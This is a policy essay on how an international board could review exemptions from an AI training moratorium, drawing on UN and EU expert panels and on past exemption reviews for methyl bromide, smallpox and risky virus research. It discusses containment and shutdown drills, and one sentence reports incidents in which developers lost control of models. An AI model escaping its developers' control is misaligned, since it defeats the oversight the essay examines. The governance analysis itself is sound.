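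Some of the errors were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a problem at that level in September 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

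Forecasters have done well over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median forecasts in one survey with actual scores at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI scored 82% against a forecast of 62%. This error is worrying because a board would care more about hacking than about mathematics.

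Company leaders came closest, but a board should not leave forecasting to them for that reason. Their predictions were public and covered the whole industry, whereas a leader applying for an exemption has reasons to exaggerate the benefits and play down the dangers. Todd's scores also don't show how well any of these groups can predict the dangerous abilities of a particular model. And the scores come from a period when progress was speeding up. A moratorium should slow progress, and forecasters who learned to expect acceleration might then overestimate it.

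The record shows that knowing about AI and forecasting it well are different skills, and that people can improve. Todd traces some of the early misses to statistical mistakes, such as treating a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as equal to one from 2% to 4%. On the kind of curve these scores follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is equal to one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected this and another mistake, and the later forecasts were more accurate. A board should have each member write down numerical predictions for every run it approves, and have a statistician score them afterwards.

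Todd's record is also relevant to the necessity test. Capabilities arrived early, but most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Similarly, the institute's model may be as capable as promised and still take many years to improve anyone's treatment.

### A narrow board or a broad one?

The best argument for a narrow board of AI and security specialists is that members who can't follow the evidence have to trust someone who can, who may be the most confident colleague or, worse, the applicant. Adding a clinician, an economist and a lawyer to a panel of four engineers gives the board three people whom a good presentation might persuade, rather than three independent opinions about containment. A narrow board also has room for two members from the same field, who can catch each other's mistakes.

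The argument for a broad board is that specialists from one community share blind spots, as the survey on mathematics shows, and tend to treat choices about values as technical. An engineer cannot learn from training runs how much risk to strangers a possible cancer drug justifies. The board would also need both technical and medical members to avoid having to take the institute's word on containment or medicine.

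Existing proposals fall between these positions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors with deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. It includes governance because risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and the way a company makes decisions, so a flawless examination of the model alone can still lead to the wrong conclusion. But these auditors would check a developer's claims against standards and would not have to decide whether anyone needs the model. The list therefore has no pharmacologists or economists, and a board that copied it could judge a model's risks but not the need for it.

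*Who Can Say No?* proposes an independent body with five seats, which would review who controls AI systems, not the models themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside a company can stop a run, who outside can check that decision, and what happens when development moves faster than checking. A satisfactory answer must include a named person, a date, a measurable number, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation (or an admission that nobody has).

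Five people could probably do that job without knowing much about neural networks, since Rosenbacke and colleagues compare their questions to an auditor's. Those questions include one that a panel of AI researchers might forget to ask, which is whether the institute's director can overrule the person who orders a shutdown. If the director can, even a perfect drill is weak evidence that a real shutdown would happen. The comparison with auditors doesn't show that the five could also judge the institute's safety case.

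The case for a narrow board is stronger than the case for a broad one on safety, but weaker on necessity. An exemption board should judge these separately anyway, so it can use different people for each. Specialists should decide whether the evidence meets the safety standard, and a wider group, including people from medicine and economics, should decide whether the training run is needed. The treaty or its annexes should set the acceptable level of risk beforehand, so that the specialists don't have to choose it while reviewing an application.

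### Permanent members or specialists on call?

If every field had a permanent seat on the board, the same people would remember earlier decisions, and nobody could exclude an inconvenient specialist. But medicine alone covers dozens of specialities, and the next application might concern driverless cars. Permanent members also lose touch with their fields. An engineer who left the work in 2025 would have missed the recent acceleration in OpenAI's loss figures.

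The alternative is a small core that calls in specialists, much as Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations use subcontractors or form consortia when they lack the necessary breadth. This is cheaper and needs fewer scarce experts. Its main weakness is that the core may not realise when it needs a specialist. A core of software engineers could see only ordinary scientific papers in the institute's training data and never think to call a biosecurity specialist. Whoever selects the specialists can also influence the answer by choosing someone known to be lenient or strict.

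Fixed rules can deal with most of this. The board's charter should list the features of an application that require a specialist, and someone other than the core members should draw the specialists from an approved roster. The specialists should see earlier decisions on similar requests and should return if the institute later asks to change its plan.

A reasonable division would be:

| Expertise | Place on the board | When it is needed |
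|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Core | Every request |
| Alignment and interpretability | Core | Every request |
| Evaluation, statistics and forecasting | Core | Every request |
| Computer security | Core | Every request |
| Safety assurance | Core | Every request |
| Economics | Core, for necessity only | Every request |
| Biosecurity | On call | Any general-purpose model, or any run using biological or chemical data |
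| The field the model would serve | On call, at least two people | Every request, with different specialists each time |
| Law | Permanent staff | Drafting conditions and checking consistency |

Nobody has tested a board like this, and the least certain choice is probably whether the biosecurity specialist should be a core member or join only for some requests. If most applicants want to train general-purpose models, the board would need the specialist almost every time and should make them a core member. Either way, the board reviewing the institute's request would include a biosecurity specialist and at least two drug researchers, preferably ones who do not expect to use the model.

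## Should experts, state delegates or independent members hold the seats?

The biosecurity specialist who reviews the medical institute's request could join the board in three ways. A government could send them as a state delegate, who represents it and votes on its instructions. A government could instead nominate them as an expert who serves in a personal capacity. Or a process outside any one government's control could choose them from an open field of candidates. The specialist has the same knowledge in each case, but the method of selection affects who can reward or punish them for a vote, and so how far other governments will believe them.

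### How three existing bodies fill their seats

Governments have recently created two expert panels on AI and have had a similar committee on toxic chemicals since 2005. None of the three can permit or forbid a training run, but their founding documents show how states decided who would hold the seats.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes an annual assessment of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the EU's scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The POPs Review Committee recommends which persistent organic pollutants (toxic chemicals that last for years in the environment)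 states should restrict under the Stockholm Convention. Its terms are in the Convention's *Establishment of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*.

| | UN AI panel | EU scientific panel | POPs Review Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 40 | At most 60 | 31 |
| Who puts names forward | Candidates answer an open call; the Secretary-General recommends 40 | Experts answer an open call | Governments designate one expert each |
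| Who appoints | General Assembly | European Commission | The treaty's member states, meeting as the Conference of the Parties |
| National or regional limits | At most two people of one nationality | One to three from each country in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), which together hold at least four-fifths of the seats | Africa 8, Asia and Pacific 8, Central and Eastern Europe 3, Latin America and Caribbean 5, Western Europe and others 7 |
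| Term | Three years | Two years, renewable | Four years, at most two terms in a row |
| Members' interests | Members must disclose them; no duty to publish | The secretariat publishes them | Members declare them; access is restricted |

The UN's Scientific Panel on AI drew more than 2,600 candidates, or about 65 for each seat, according to Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The UN's telecommunication agency, its digital office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. The members' term began on 12 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the EU panel's 60 members on 1 June.

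The two AI panels differ most on ties to developers. An EU expert cannot work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The UN resolution excludes only the UN's own employees, and allows up to two people from the same company if they disclose the tie. Tony Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four UN panel members whose main job is at a large American technology company.

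The UN panel's remit also excludes military AI. An exemption board could hardly do the same, because a general-purpose model's abilities do not divide neatly into civilian and military ones.

### Delegates who vote on instructions

When state delegates agree, their governments have agreed, which no other kind of member can offer. A moratorium lasts only as long as states keep to it, and a government whose own delegate approved a rival's training run would find it hard to denounce the run later as cheating. Delegates can also draw on their ministries' scientists and on secret intelligence about the applicant. Rivals don't have to trust each other, because each has its own vote. The MIRI draft applies this principle by requiring both American and Chinese approval.

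State delegates have to follow orders from their governments, so a developer gains far more by persuading a government than by befriending its delegate. Many governments see their leading AI companies as national assets, so the delegate from the applicant's country would often advocate for the applicant.

Delegates can also trade votes. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory apply in the same month, both with weak safety cases. The two governments could agree to approve both requests regardless of what the safety cases show. Each would get its model, and everyone else would share the risk. Foreign ministries tend to choose delegates for their negotiating skill, which makes such deals more likely.

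Defenders of delegates can argue that governments will bargain over exemptions whoever sits on the board, and that a formal vote is better than private pressure on supposedly neutral experts. They are probably right, and this is a reason to give states a vote at some stage, but it doesn't justify letting them judge whether the institute's containment would hold.

### Experts whom governments nominate

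The POPs committee is the clearest example of the second route. The Conference of the Parties decides which governments fill vacant seats, and each chosen government designates a specialist in assessing or managing chemicals and submits that person's curriculum vitae. China was among the first governments to fill a seat.

This route sets a minimum of competence that the first one lacks. Governments also know of people who would never answer an open call, such as scientists in state laboratories. Choosing members this way helps with trust too, because if a specialist chosen by Beijing examines an American safety case and finds it sound, Beijing has more reason to believe the result than if any foreign panel had reached it.

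An expert nominated by a government may in practice be its delegate. The committee's founding terms neither say that members serve in a personal capacity nor forbid them to take instructions. The Stockholm Convention's *Rules of procedure for preventing and dealing with conflicts of interest* require members to act in good faith for the good of the process. But the rules make governments primarily responsible for compliance, and experts submit their declarations of interests to the secretariat through the governments that chose them. Apart from one open question at the end, the declaration form covers only ties to commercial entities, so an official in a ministry that promotes the chemical industry could truthfully report no commercial ties.

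A member in a first term also has a reason to please their government, since they would presumably need its support for a second. An exemption board could reduce this influence and still let governments nominate members. Each government could nominate four people with different employers and let someone else choose among them, and members could serve one long, non-renewable term. These changes would help most with members from countries where scientists can find work outside the state. Elsewhere, legal immunity might protect members while they are in office, but the government would still control their careers afterwards.

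### Members whom an independent process selects

An open call is the best of the three routes for finding members who are competent and able to resist governments. It reaches the most candidates, including people whose own governments dislike them, and no government can legitimately give orders to a member chosen this way.

Choosing members for their expertise is weaker on legitimacy. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries when states were designing the UN panel, describes a sharp dispute over the role of governments. The bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominations and some link, however tenuous, through which to guide the panel. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. A seemingly neutral search for outstanding AI expertise is likely to favour people from famous institutions, most of which are in rich countries. A government without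 such institutions may therefore see nomination as its only way to be represented.

The body that runs the process also gains a good deal of power. In the EU, the European Commission sets the number of seats on the expert panel, appoints its members and chooses who works on each task. Its AI Office helps run the secretariat, can dismiss an expert who breaks the independence rules, and can turn down the experts' requests for a developer's documents. A majority of the panel can send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert, but the office decides whether to act on it.

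These arrangements suit advisers to an enforcement agency. If one office had the same powers over an exemption board, every government and developer that wanted a particular result would pressure that office. The usual remedy is to divide the powers. The UN partly did this by having separate bodies screen the candidates, recommend the list and make the appointments. An exemption board could go further by giving the power to dismiss members to someone who had no part in appointing them.

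### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

Board members who are independent of governments may still depend on industry, which pays for much AI research. The UN panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown that it was independent of either industry or states.

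Their complaint about industry is about what the public can check. The panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that originated in technology wealth) but gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of members' interests. The report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its own claims about capabilities rely heavily on developers' evidence. It presents a broad consensus, adding only that "no member endorses every point", so readers can't tell which findings the 40 experts disputed.

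Tucker and colleagues' criticism is weaker on the role of states. They find it unclear whether governments can filter the panel's text, as they do at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) by approving the summary for policymakers line by line. The founding resolution gives governments no power to approve or edit the report, and Oweke thinks the panel has broad freedom to set its own methods. Governments still have a cruder form of influence, because the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference when it reviews its digital policy at its 82nd session.

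The critics say they have found no evidence of capture. They do not oppose having a panel, since Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended it. They want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, published declarations, pooled funding, and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat. The secretariat sits in the UN's digital office, which has its own policies to promote. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give that office the job.

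The panel does not seem to have answered these points one by one. UN officials had praised its independence at the launch, before the criticism appeared. Guterres called the report "independent science, drawn from every region", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described its findings as "independently verified" in a UN press release. The closest thing to a reply was reported in September in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). The UN partly conceded the point by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest, after Byline Times investigated the panel's links with funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

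An acknowledged conflict doesn't make the panel's findings wrong, and readers can check them against the published research that the report summarises. But an exemption board would rule on confidential plans, so outsiders could examine little except the members and their ties. The EU's practice is a better model for such a board. The European Commission publishes a biography and a declaration of interests for each of its 60 experts.

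### Would Washington and Beijing accept a panel without their own nationals?

A government probably won't accept a panel with none of its nationals, but including them is far from enough to win its support. The UN resolution on the AI panel passed by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations. The United States still objected, although the panel has two American members. Lovelace, speaking for the Trump administration, said that it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, the Philippine news outlet Inquirer reported.

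The panel can only write reports, so a board able to stop an American company would presumably meet much more resistance. But if the United States had joined a moratorium, it would already have given up some authority, and its general objection would be much weaker. The complaint about selection would still matter. A board could answer it by publishing its criteria and its reasons for each appointment, which would be easy to do.

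There is less evidence about China. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the UN panel's findings without criticism. That shows very little, because the report contains no demands on Chinese laboratories and the Chinese government loses nothing by responding politely.

The EU panel has two American members and one Chinese member, but the European Commission chose them and they serve in a personal capacity, so neither the US nor the Chinese government has any reason to treat them as its representatives. A government wants somebody whose judgement it trusts, and nationality is a poor guide to that. For example, an American who had spent years attacking the administration's AI policy could hold an American seat without reassuring the White House.

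Rival governments might accept independent members more readily if each could reject a few candidates before the board heard its first case. A government that had used its rejections, say five names out of sixty, would find it harder to disown the remaining members when they ruled against it. The MIRI draft applies a similar idea to inspection teams, whose members both governments must approve. But governments would tend to reject the most outspoken candidates, who may also be the most willing to refuse a powerful applicant. A small, fixed number of rejections would limit this effect, while an unlimited veto would let either side exclude everyone who had ever annoyed it.

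Each rival state would probably still insist on at least one member it trusted. Such a member can confirm that the board saw the evidence and treated the applicant fairly. Their vote should not count towards the finding when the applicant is a developer from their own country.

### Does regional balance conflict with expertise?

The UN's limit of two people per nationality makes it harder to appoint people who understand very large training runs, because that knowledge is concentrated in a few companies, mostly American and Chinese. Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four of the 40 seats. A Swede who works at a Californian laboratory counts as Swedish, which loosens the limit a little, but most people with this experience would still be competing for a handful of places.

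Regional quotas are even more restrictive on a small board. With the POPs committee's proportions, a board of twelve would have three members from Africa, three from Asia and the Pacific, three from Western Europe "and others", two from Latin America and the Caribbean, and one from Central and Eastern Europe. The United States would share its group's three seats with Canada, Australia and all of Western Europe, and China would share its group's three with India, Japan and South Korea. If each region chose its members separately, the board could easily end up with four computer security specialists and nobody who had trained a large model.

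The POPs committee can invite up to 30 outside experts, which should fill such gaps, but it may not use this power much. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC-8)* (2012) records that 26 of the 31 members and one invited expert attended that meeting. Quotas can also leave seats empty. The Rotterdam Convention, a related treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, has its own review committee. UNEP/FAO, the UN agencies that serve the treaty, recorded "No decision taken" for Eastern Europe in the list of members whose terms began in May 2026.

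The EU handles the problem better by putting competence first. Each country should have at least one national on the panel, but only if a qualified person applies and the panel still covers the necessary fields. The Commission still found members from all 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway, so only Liechtenstein is missing. Nationals of these countries hold 49 of the 60 seats, one more than the minimum. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a fairly rich region with many universities, and a panel of 60 has room for 30 countries, unlike a board of twelve.

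A long list of countries also doesn't guarantee a wide pool of people. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as co-chair of the UN panel, and he also sits on the EU one.

Regional balance is desirable for practical as well as diplomatic reasons. Countries that have agreed not to train large models will want a say in who gets an exception, and they may also know things that the specialists do not. If the medical institute promised new malaria drugs, a clinician from Uganda could judge better than an engineer from California whether Ugandan patients lack effective drugs or lack clinics that can supply them. That knowledge helps the board judge whether the run is necessary, but is almost no help in judging whether containment will hold. Regional quotas therefore belong in the wider group that judges necessity. The safety specialists need only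 a limit on members per nationality, which the board should apply after it has established who is qualified.

### Experts find the facts, states decide

States can keep the final decision without judging the technical evidence themselves. The POPs committee, for example, examines a chemical and makes a recommendation, but the Conference of the Parties takes the final decision, as IISD notes in its account of a 2022 meeting.

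While states were negotiating the UN panel, Morse, Trager and Lall at Oxford proposed a more elaborate version in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). A committee of 15 to 20 experts, none currently working for industry or a government, would write an annual report. A council of 40 states would approve the experts' appointment and then their report. The council could change a passage only if two-thirds of its members voted to do so, but any state could add a footnote of dissent. Morse and colleagues point to civil aviation, where a council of 36 states appoints the expert body, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board of 35 states approves changes to safety standards.

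With all 40 states voting, a change would need 27 votes, so a few governments could not weaken a finding. But approving the whole report would also need two-thirds, so 14 states could block a report they lacked the votes to amend. The General Assembly instead created a single panel of individuals with no council above it.

The Oxford design would need two changes before it suited exemptions. First, states should be able to send the experts' findings back with questions but not edit them. A council that could edit them might turn "containment would probably fail" into "containment faces challenges". In an annual report that would make one sentence vaguer, but on an exemption board it could change the outcome.

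The second change is to make the experts' refusal final. States could still refuse a run that the experts considered safe, for political or military reasons outside the safety case, but they could not approve one that the experts considered unsafe. The American and Chinese governments could then trade votes only over runs that had already met the safety standard. The POPs committee offers no such protection, because the Conference of the Parties can disregard its recommendations.

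Critics of two-tier designs argue that facts and values don't separate cleanly. Setting the acceptable level of risk in the treaty removes much of this problem, but not all of it. If the specialists think the chance of a containment failure is between one in a thousand and one in ten, choosing which figure to compare with the limit is partly a decision about how cautious to be. The treaty should settle that too, preferably by requiring them to use the higher figure.

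Giving experts a binding veto also gives governments more reason to influence who sits on the panel, because its finding could stop a national project. Appointments would therefore need much stronger protection than those to an advisory panel. Members of an advisory panel would face less pressure, but governments could ignore their warnings. For a decision that could be impossible to reverse, the veto seems worth the extra pressure, provided that no government can remove a member for using the veto.

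Two tiers also take time. Oweke gives six to seven years for an IPCC assessment and three for its counterpart on biodiversity, though these are surveys of whole fields. Smaller tasks can be done much faster. The EU's AI Office has two weeks to process an alert from its panel, and the panel held a special meeting in October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Delay is also less dangerous under a moratorium than elsewhere, because the run stays forbidden until both tiers approve it, though a late decision costs the applicant money and may deprive patients of a useful drug.

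An open, independent process would then select the safety specialists, and each of the main rivals could reject a few candidates. Governments in every region would nominate people to judge whether a training run is necessary, and state delegates would sit only on the council. The experts' veto is the least plausible part, because it would require the United States and China to give up the power to approve their own developers' runs. The American reaction to a panel that only writes reports suggests that the United States, at least, is far from agreeing to this.

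## What happened when expert committees reviewed exemptions before?

Governments have asked expert committees to judge exceptions to restrictions on methyl bromide, live smallpox virus, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The US Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee is another precedent. The experts only advised governments or officials, who made the final decisions, so these cases don't show how well the binding veto that would suit an AI board would work. They are better evidence of how reviewers cope with applicants who know more than they do, and of what happens when an agency controls which requests the reviewers see.

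### Methyl bromide: what a government had to show

Members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed to phase out methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, buildings and stored goods. The United States ended production and imports on 1 January 2005, apart from certain exemptions (EPA 2005). Developing countries had a later deadline.

The treaty's members had agreed the terms for exemptions in 1997, in *Decision IX/6*, published by the UN Environment Programme. A use is "critical" only if going without methyl bromide would cause a significant market disruption, and if the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a country may produce or import the gas for that use only if it has taken all feasible steps to reduce the amount used and the emissions, existing stocks are insufficient,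 and it is making an "appropriate effort" to develop alternatives and get regulators to approve them.

The last condition is the most useful one for AI. It would require the medical institute to show that no permitted model can do the job today, and that the institute is working on methods that would make a second exemption unnecessary. A developer that reapplied every year with the same argument and no research on such methods would not meet the condition.

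In the decision, the parties asked their experts to review only whether alternatives existed and whether the country had met the further conditions. Each government judged for its own farmers whether a shortage would disrupt the market.

### From the farm to the parties

A strawberry grower who wanted an exemption from the treaty had to apply through a national government. In the United States, the EPA invited applications from users each year, as its *Critical Use Exemption Information* describes, and the government then nominated the uses it supported to the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee. In early 2004 the committee had 35 members and two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. It reported to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which sent recommendations to the parties, who usually decided by consensus.

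The first large round of requests, for use in 2005, went badly. The committee often could not work out why an alternative would fail in the circumstances a government described. In October 2003 the panel put these requests in a new category, "noted", which meant that the experts had accepted the government's statement without being able to confirm it. UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004) gives the quantities:

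| Requests in the 2003 round | Tonnes | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All requests for 2005 | 15,838 | 100% |
| "Noted" in October 2003 | 10,514 | 66% |
| "Noted", then recommended by March 2004 | 8,511 | 54% |
| All recommended for 2005 | 13,158 | 83% |

So for about two-thirds of the tonnage, the experts initially took the applicant's word on the central question. The parties told them to sort the "noted" requests into "recommended", "not recommended" and "unable to assess". Within a few months the experts had recommended 44 of the 47, in whole or in part. Governments may have supplied better evidence in the meantime, or the experts may have found it awkward to refuse; the totals are consistent with both.

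The experts also had trouble with the criteria. Seven years after the parties adopted them, the committee was still asking what "economic feasibility" meant and how much effort to find alternatives was "appropriate". And it had to recommend a substantial number of requests because national or local rules forbade available alternatives. A government could in effect make the gas necessary by failing to approve the substitutes. Similarly, a state could make its own institute's training run look necessary by barring its hospitals from using foreign AI models, so a board should ask whether the applicant's own government caused the shortage.

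### The deadlock of 2003 and 2004

At their regular meeting in 2003, the parties failed to agree on the exemptions, the conditions for granting them, the committee's working procedures, or new limits for developing countries. They held two informal consultations and then, in March 2004, their first extraordinary meeting, nine months before the American phase-out date.

Several delegates in Montreal complained about the quantities. Some developing countries were giving up methyl bromide ahead of schedule, and their farmers would have to compete with exempted farmers in richer countries. Other delegates feared that large exemptions would damage the treaty, while some warned that too little flexibility could prevent any consensus. Delegates also disagreed about how long exemptions should last. Three-year exemptions had general support in the consultations, but the panel warned that approving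 more than one year at a time might discourage users from adopting alternatives.

The parties responded partly by reforming the committee. Under UNEP's *Decision Ex.I/5*, 12 representatives from developing countries and 12 from developed countries would review the committee's membership, procedures and conflict-of-interest forms. Only about 30% of its members came from developing countries, against a goal of about 50%. The parties also wanted agricultural economists, whom they had requested in an earlier decision, and people with first-hand experience of replacing methyl bromide.

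That last request is hard to reconcile with strict rules on conflicts of interest. People who have replaced methyl bromide on a commercial scale have often worked for growers, who gain if the committee approves requests, or for companies that sell substitutes, which gain if it refuses them. An AI board would have the same problem with an engineer from a rival laboratory, who would have the right experience but also a reason to refuse the request. Research on whether such ties change votes has mainly covered drug advisory committees. Industry was also close to the decision itself, as chemical companies, fumigation firms and associations of strawberry and tomato growers attended the Montreal meeting as observers.

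Under the new reporting rules, if the experts rejected any part of a request, they had to publish their reasons and cite the relevant studies where they could. If they needed more information, they had to describe it clearly. The parties did not require them to explain approvals. Giving reasons for refusal is fair to applicants, but a tired committee with a long list of cases will notice that approving a request takes less work. An exemption board should have to justify its approvals at least as fully as its refusals.

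### What happened to the exemptions later

The parties adopted new review procedures for the committee at their next regular meeting, in late 2004. They also gave interim approval to 36 requests for 2006, covering 3,045 tonnes, which the committee reassessed afterwards, according to a later UNEP paper. The requests for 2006 that the committee had been unable to assess included 136 tonnes for American smokehouse ham and 130 tonnes for Italian mills, according to a UNEP list.

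For 2007 the parties set each country one limit on use and another on new production and imports. Under UNEP's *Decision XVII/9*, a country whose use limit was higher had to make up the difference from stocks. This was a sensible way to recognize a country's need without approving all the new supply it wanted. The nearest AI equivalent would be to let an institute do its research but require it to start from an existing model instead of training a new one.

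Requests for exemptions fell, and the parties noted "significant reductions" in many countries' nominations in both UNEP's *Decision XXII/6*, on exemptions for 2011 and 2012, and UNEP's *Decision XXVI/6*, on those for 2015 and 2016. In 2005 the parties had described exemptions as "limited, temporary derogations" in UNEP's *Decision Ex.II/1*, but they were still granting some more than a decade later, when UNEP's *Decision XXX/9* again required applicants to show that they were looking for alternatives.

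This is a fairly good record. Governments had to return with fresh requests, and the amounts shrank. It's less clear how much credit the reviewers deserve, since alternatives were improving and the parties were pressing one another to cut back. The process could also recover from a bad first round, because a country that got too much gas in 2005 could get less in 2006.

### Smallpox: a small world of reviewers

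The smallpox virus, variola, no longer infects anyone, but two laboratories hold authorised stocks of it. One belongs to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other to VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk. The World Health Assembly, where the World Health Organization's member states meet, has repeatedly put off destroying the stocks and allowed research on them to continue under conditions.

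The WHO convened its Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research in 1999. The committee oversees all research with live virus, safety inspections at the two sites that hold it, and the distribution of viral DNA to other laboratories. Its members come from every WHO region, including countries that don't hold the virus, and academics, public health specialists and regulators advise it. The chair, David Ulaeto, is a scientist at a British government defence laboratory, and another member is a safety officer at a university in Karachi.

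The committee sees a programme of specific projects. For 2020 to 2023, WHO slides list genome sequencing at both laboratories, including 40 virus samples at the CDC and 50 at VECTOR, and work on diagnostic tests. A scientific subcommittee examines individual proposals. According to a WHO summary, all the live-virus proposals it approved for 2013 and 2014 extended existing projects. This is natural in a mature programme, but an extension is also easier to approve than a new project, because refusal would waste work already done. The medical institute's second application, after it had paid for pre-training, would have the same advantage.

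Critics object to both the committee's advice and its closeness to the laboratories. Inger Damon, a senior CDC scientist, joined the committee in 2018, according to a National Academies biography, though her membership doesn't show that she judged the CDC's own proposals. Hardly anybody outside the two laboratories has worked with live smallpox virus, so the committee must either include people with ties to the laboratories or do without that experience. A review board for AI would face the same difficulty, because few people outside the leading developers have worked on very large training runs.

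The committee has sometimes favoured more research than other scientists wanted. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* reports that it advised letting researchers insert a fluorescent marker gene into the virus, which would help them test drugs, and letting laboratories around the world work with fragments of up to 20% of the genome. Some researchers found at least two of the committee's recommendations controversial, and the WHO still had to approve them. WHO approval matters because specialists who believe in their field's value tend to see the benefits of its next experiment readily.

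The committee has advised by consensus that the laboratories should keep the virus for research, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The Health Assembly endorsed this in 2024 and plans another review by 2029. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, has repeatedly called for the virus to be destroyed. Both sides can reasonably claim to be cautious, because keeping the virus risks an accident or theft, while destroying it ends research that might help in an outbreak. The Assembly can destroy the stocks later but can't easily reverse their destruction, so it always has a reason to wait, which helps explain how a conditional permission has lasted for decades.

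### The American virus reviews: what the group saw

In autumn 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, identified 21 projects involving such experiments. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up a group to review requests to fund this kind of work, and the government lifted the pause.

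The group had a necessity test much like the one an AI board needs. GAO's *High-Risk Research*, a 2023 report from Congress's audit office, lists the group's eight criteria. They required reviewers to find, among other things, that the benefits justified the risks, that no safer method was feasible and equally effective, and that the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident. The group consisted of HHS officials, whom its chair selected and an assistant secretary confirmed. Its recommendations did not bind the agency that would fund the research.

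The review group assessed four projects in about seven years, according to *Research Reviews*, the official account from ASPR, the HHS office that coordinated the group. Two were bird flu projects that the pause had interrupted. The group accepted both in 2018 with changes to reduce the risks, and funding resumed in 2019. NIH referred the other two in 2019 and 2024, and the group found their riskiest parts unacceptable as proposed. NIH then funded the safer parts of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one.

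GAO instead reported that the group had found the 2019 project acceptable with extra precautions, and that the researchers then switched to other methods. The outcome is the same as in the other account, but there the reviewers refused the work. Because HHS did not publish the reviews, outsiders can't tell which account is right, and so can't tell whether the group had ever refused anything before 2024.

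Critics worried more about how few cases the group reviewed than about its verdicts. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, complained that the group had reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The second complaint is doubtful, since ASPR's figures show two refusals in four cases. The first is harder to dismiss, because the group could examine only what a funding agency referred to it. An agency had to refer work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but nobody had defined that phrase. One expert told GAO that some people took it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain".

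All the referrals came from a single NIH institute. The institute that wanted to fund the research also decided whether to refer it to the group. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 projects a year involving certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most of these would not have needed the group's review, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many cases the group missed.

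The pause itself raises similar doubts. In 2016 an internal NIH committee considered whether the pause covered coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and let the work proceed. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes members who had private concerns but relied on assumptions and avoided deeper checks. The organisation campaigns against this kind of research, so this is a critic's reading of the emails. But the emails show that a few officials could decide informally whether the rules applied at all.

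### Secrecy and its costs

HHS did not disclose which officials sat in the review group. The chair told GAO that this protected members' privacy and the integrity of the process, and HHS officials said that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in such research. This is a serious reason to withhold names but a weaker one to withhold qualifications, and GAO concluded that it couldn't judge whether the group had the necessary expertise. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023), a federal advisory committee, found that the group's expertise "appears" appropriate. House Republicans had already objected that this board was itself too dependent on NIH grants to judge the matter, according to *Secretive committee on risky virus research should be more open chair says* (2022), an article in The Federalist, a conservative outlet.

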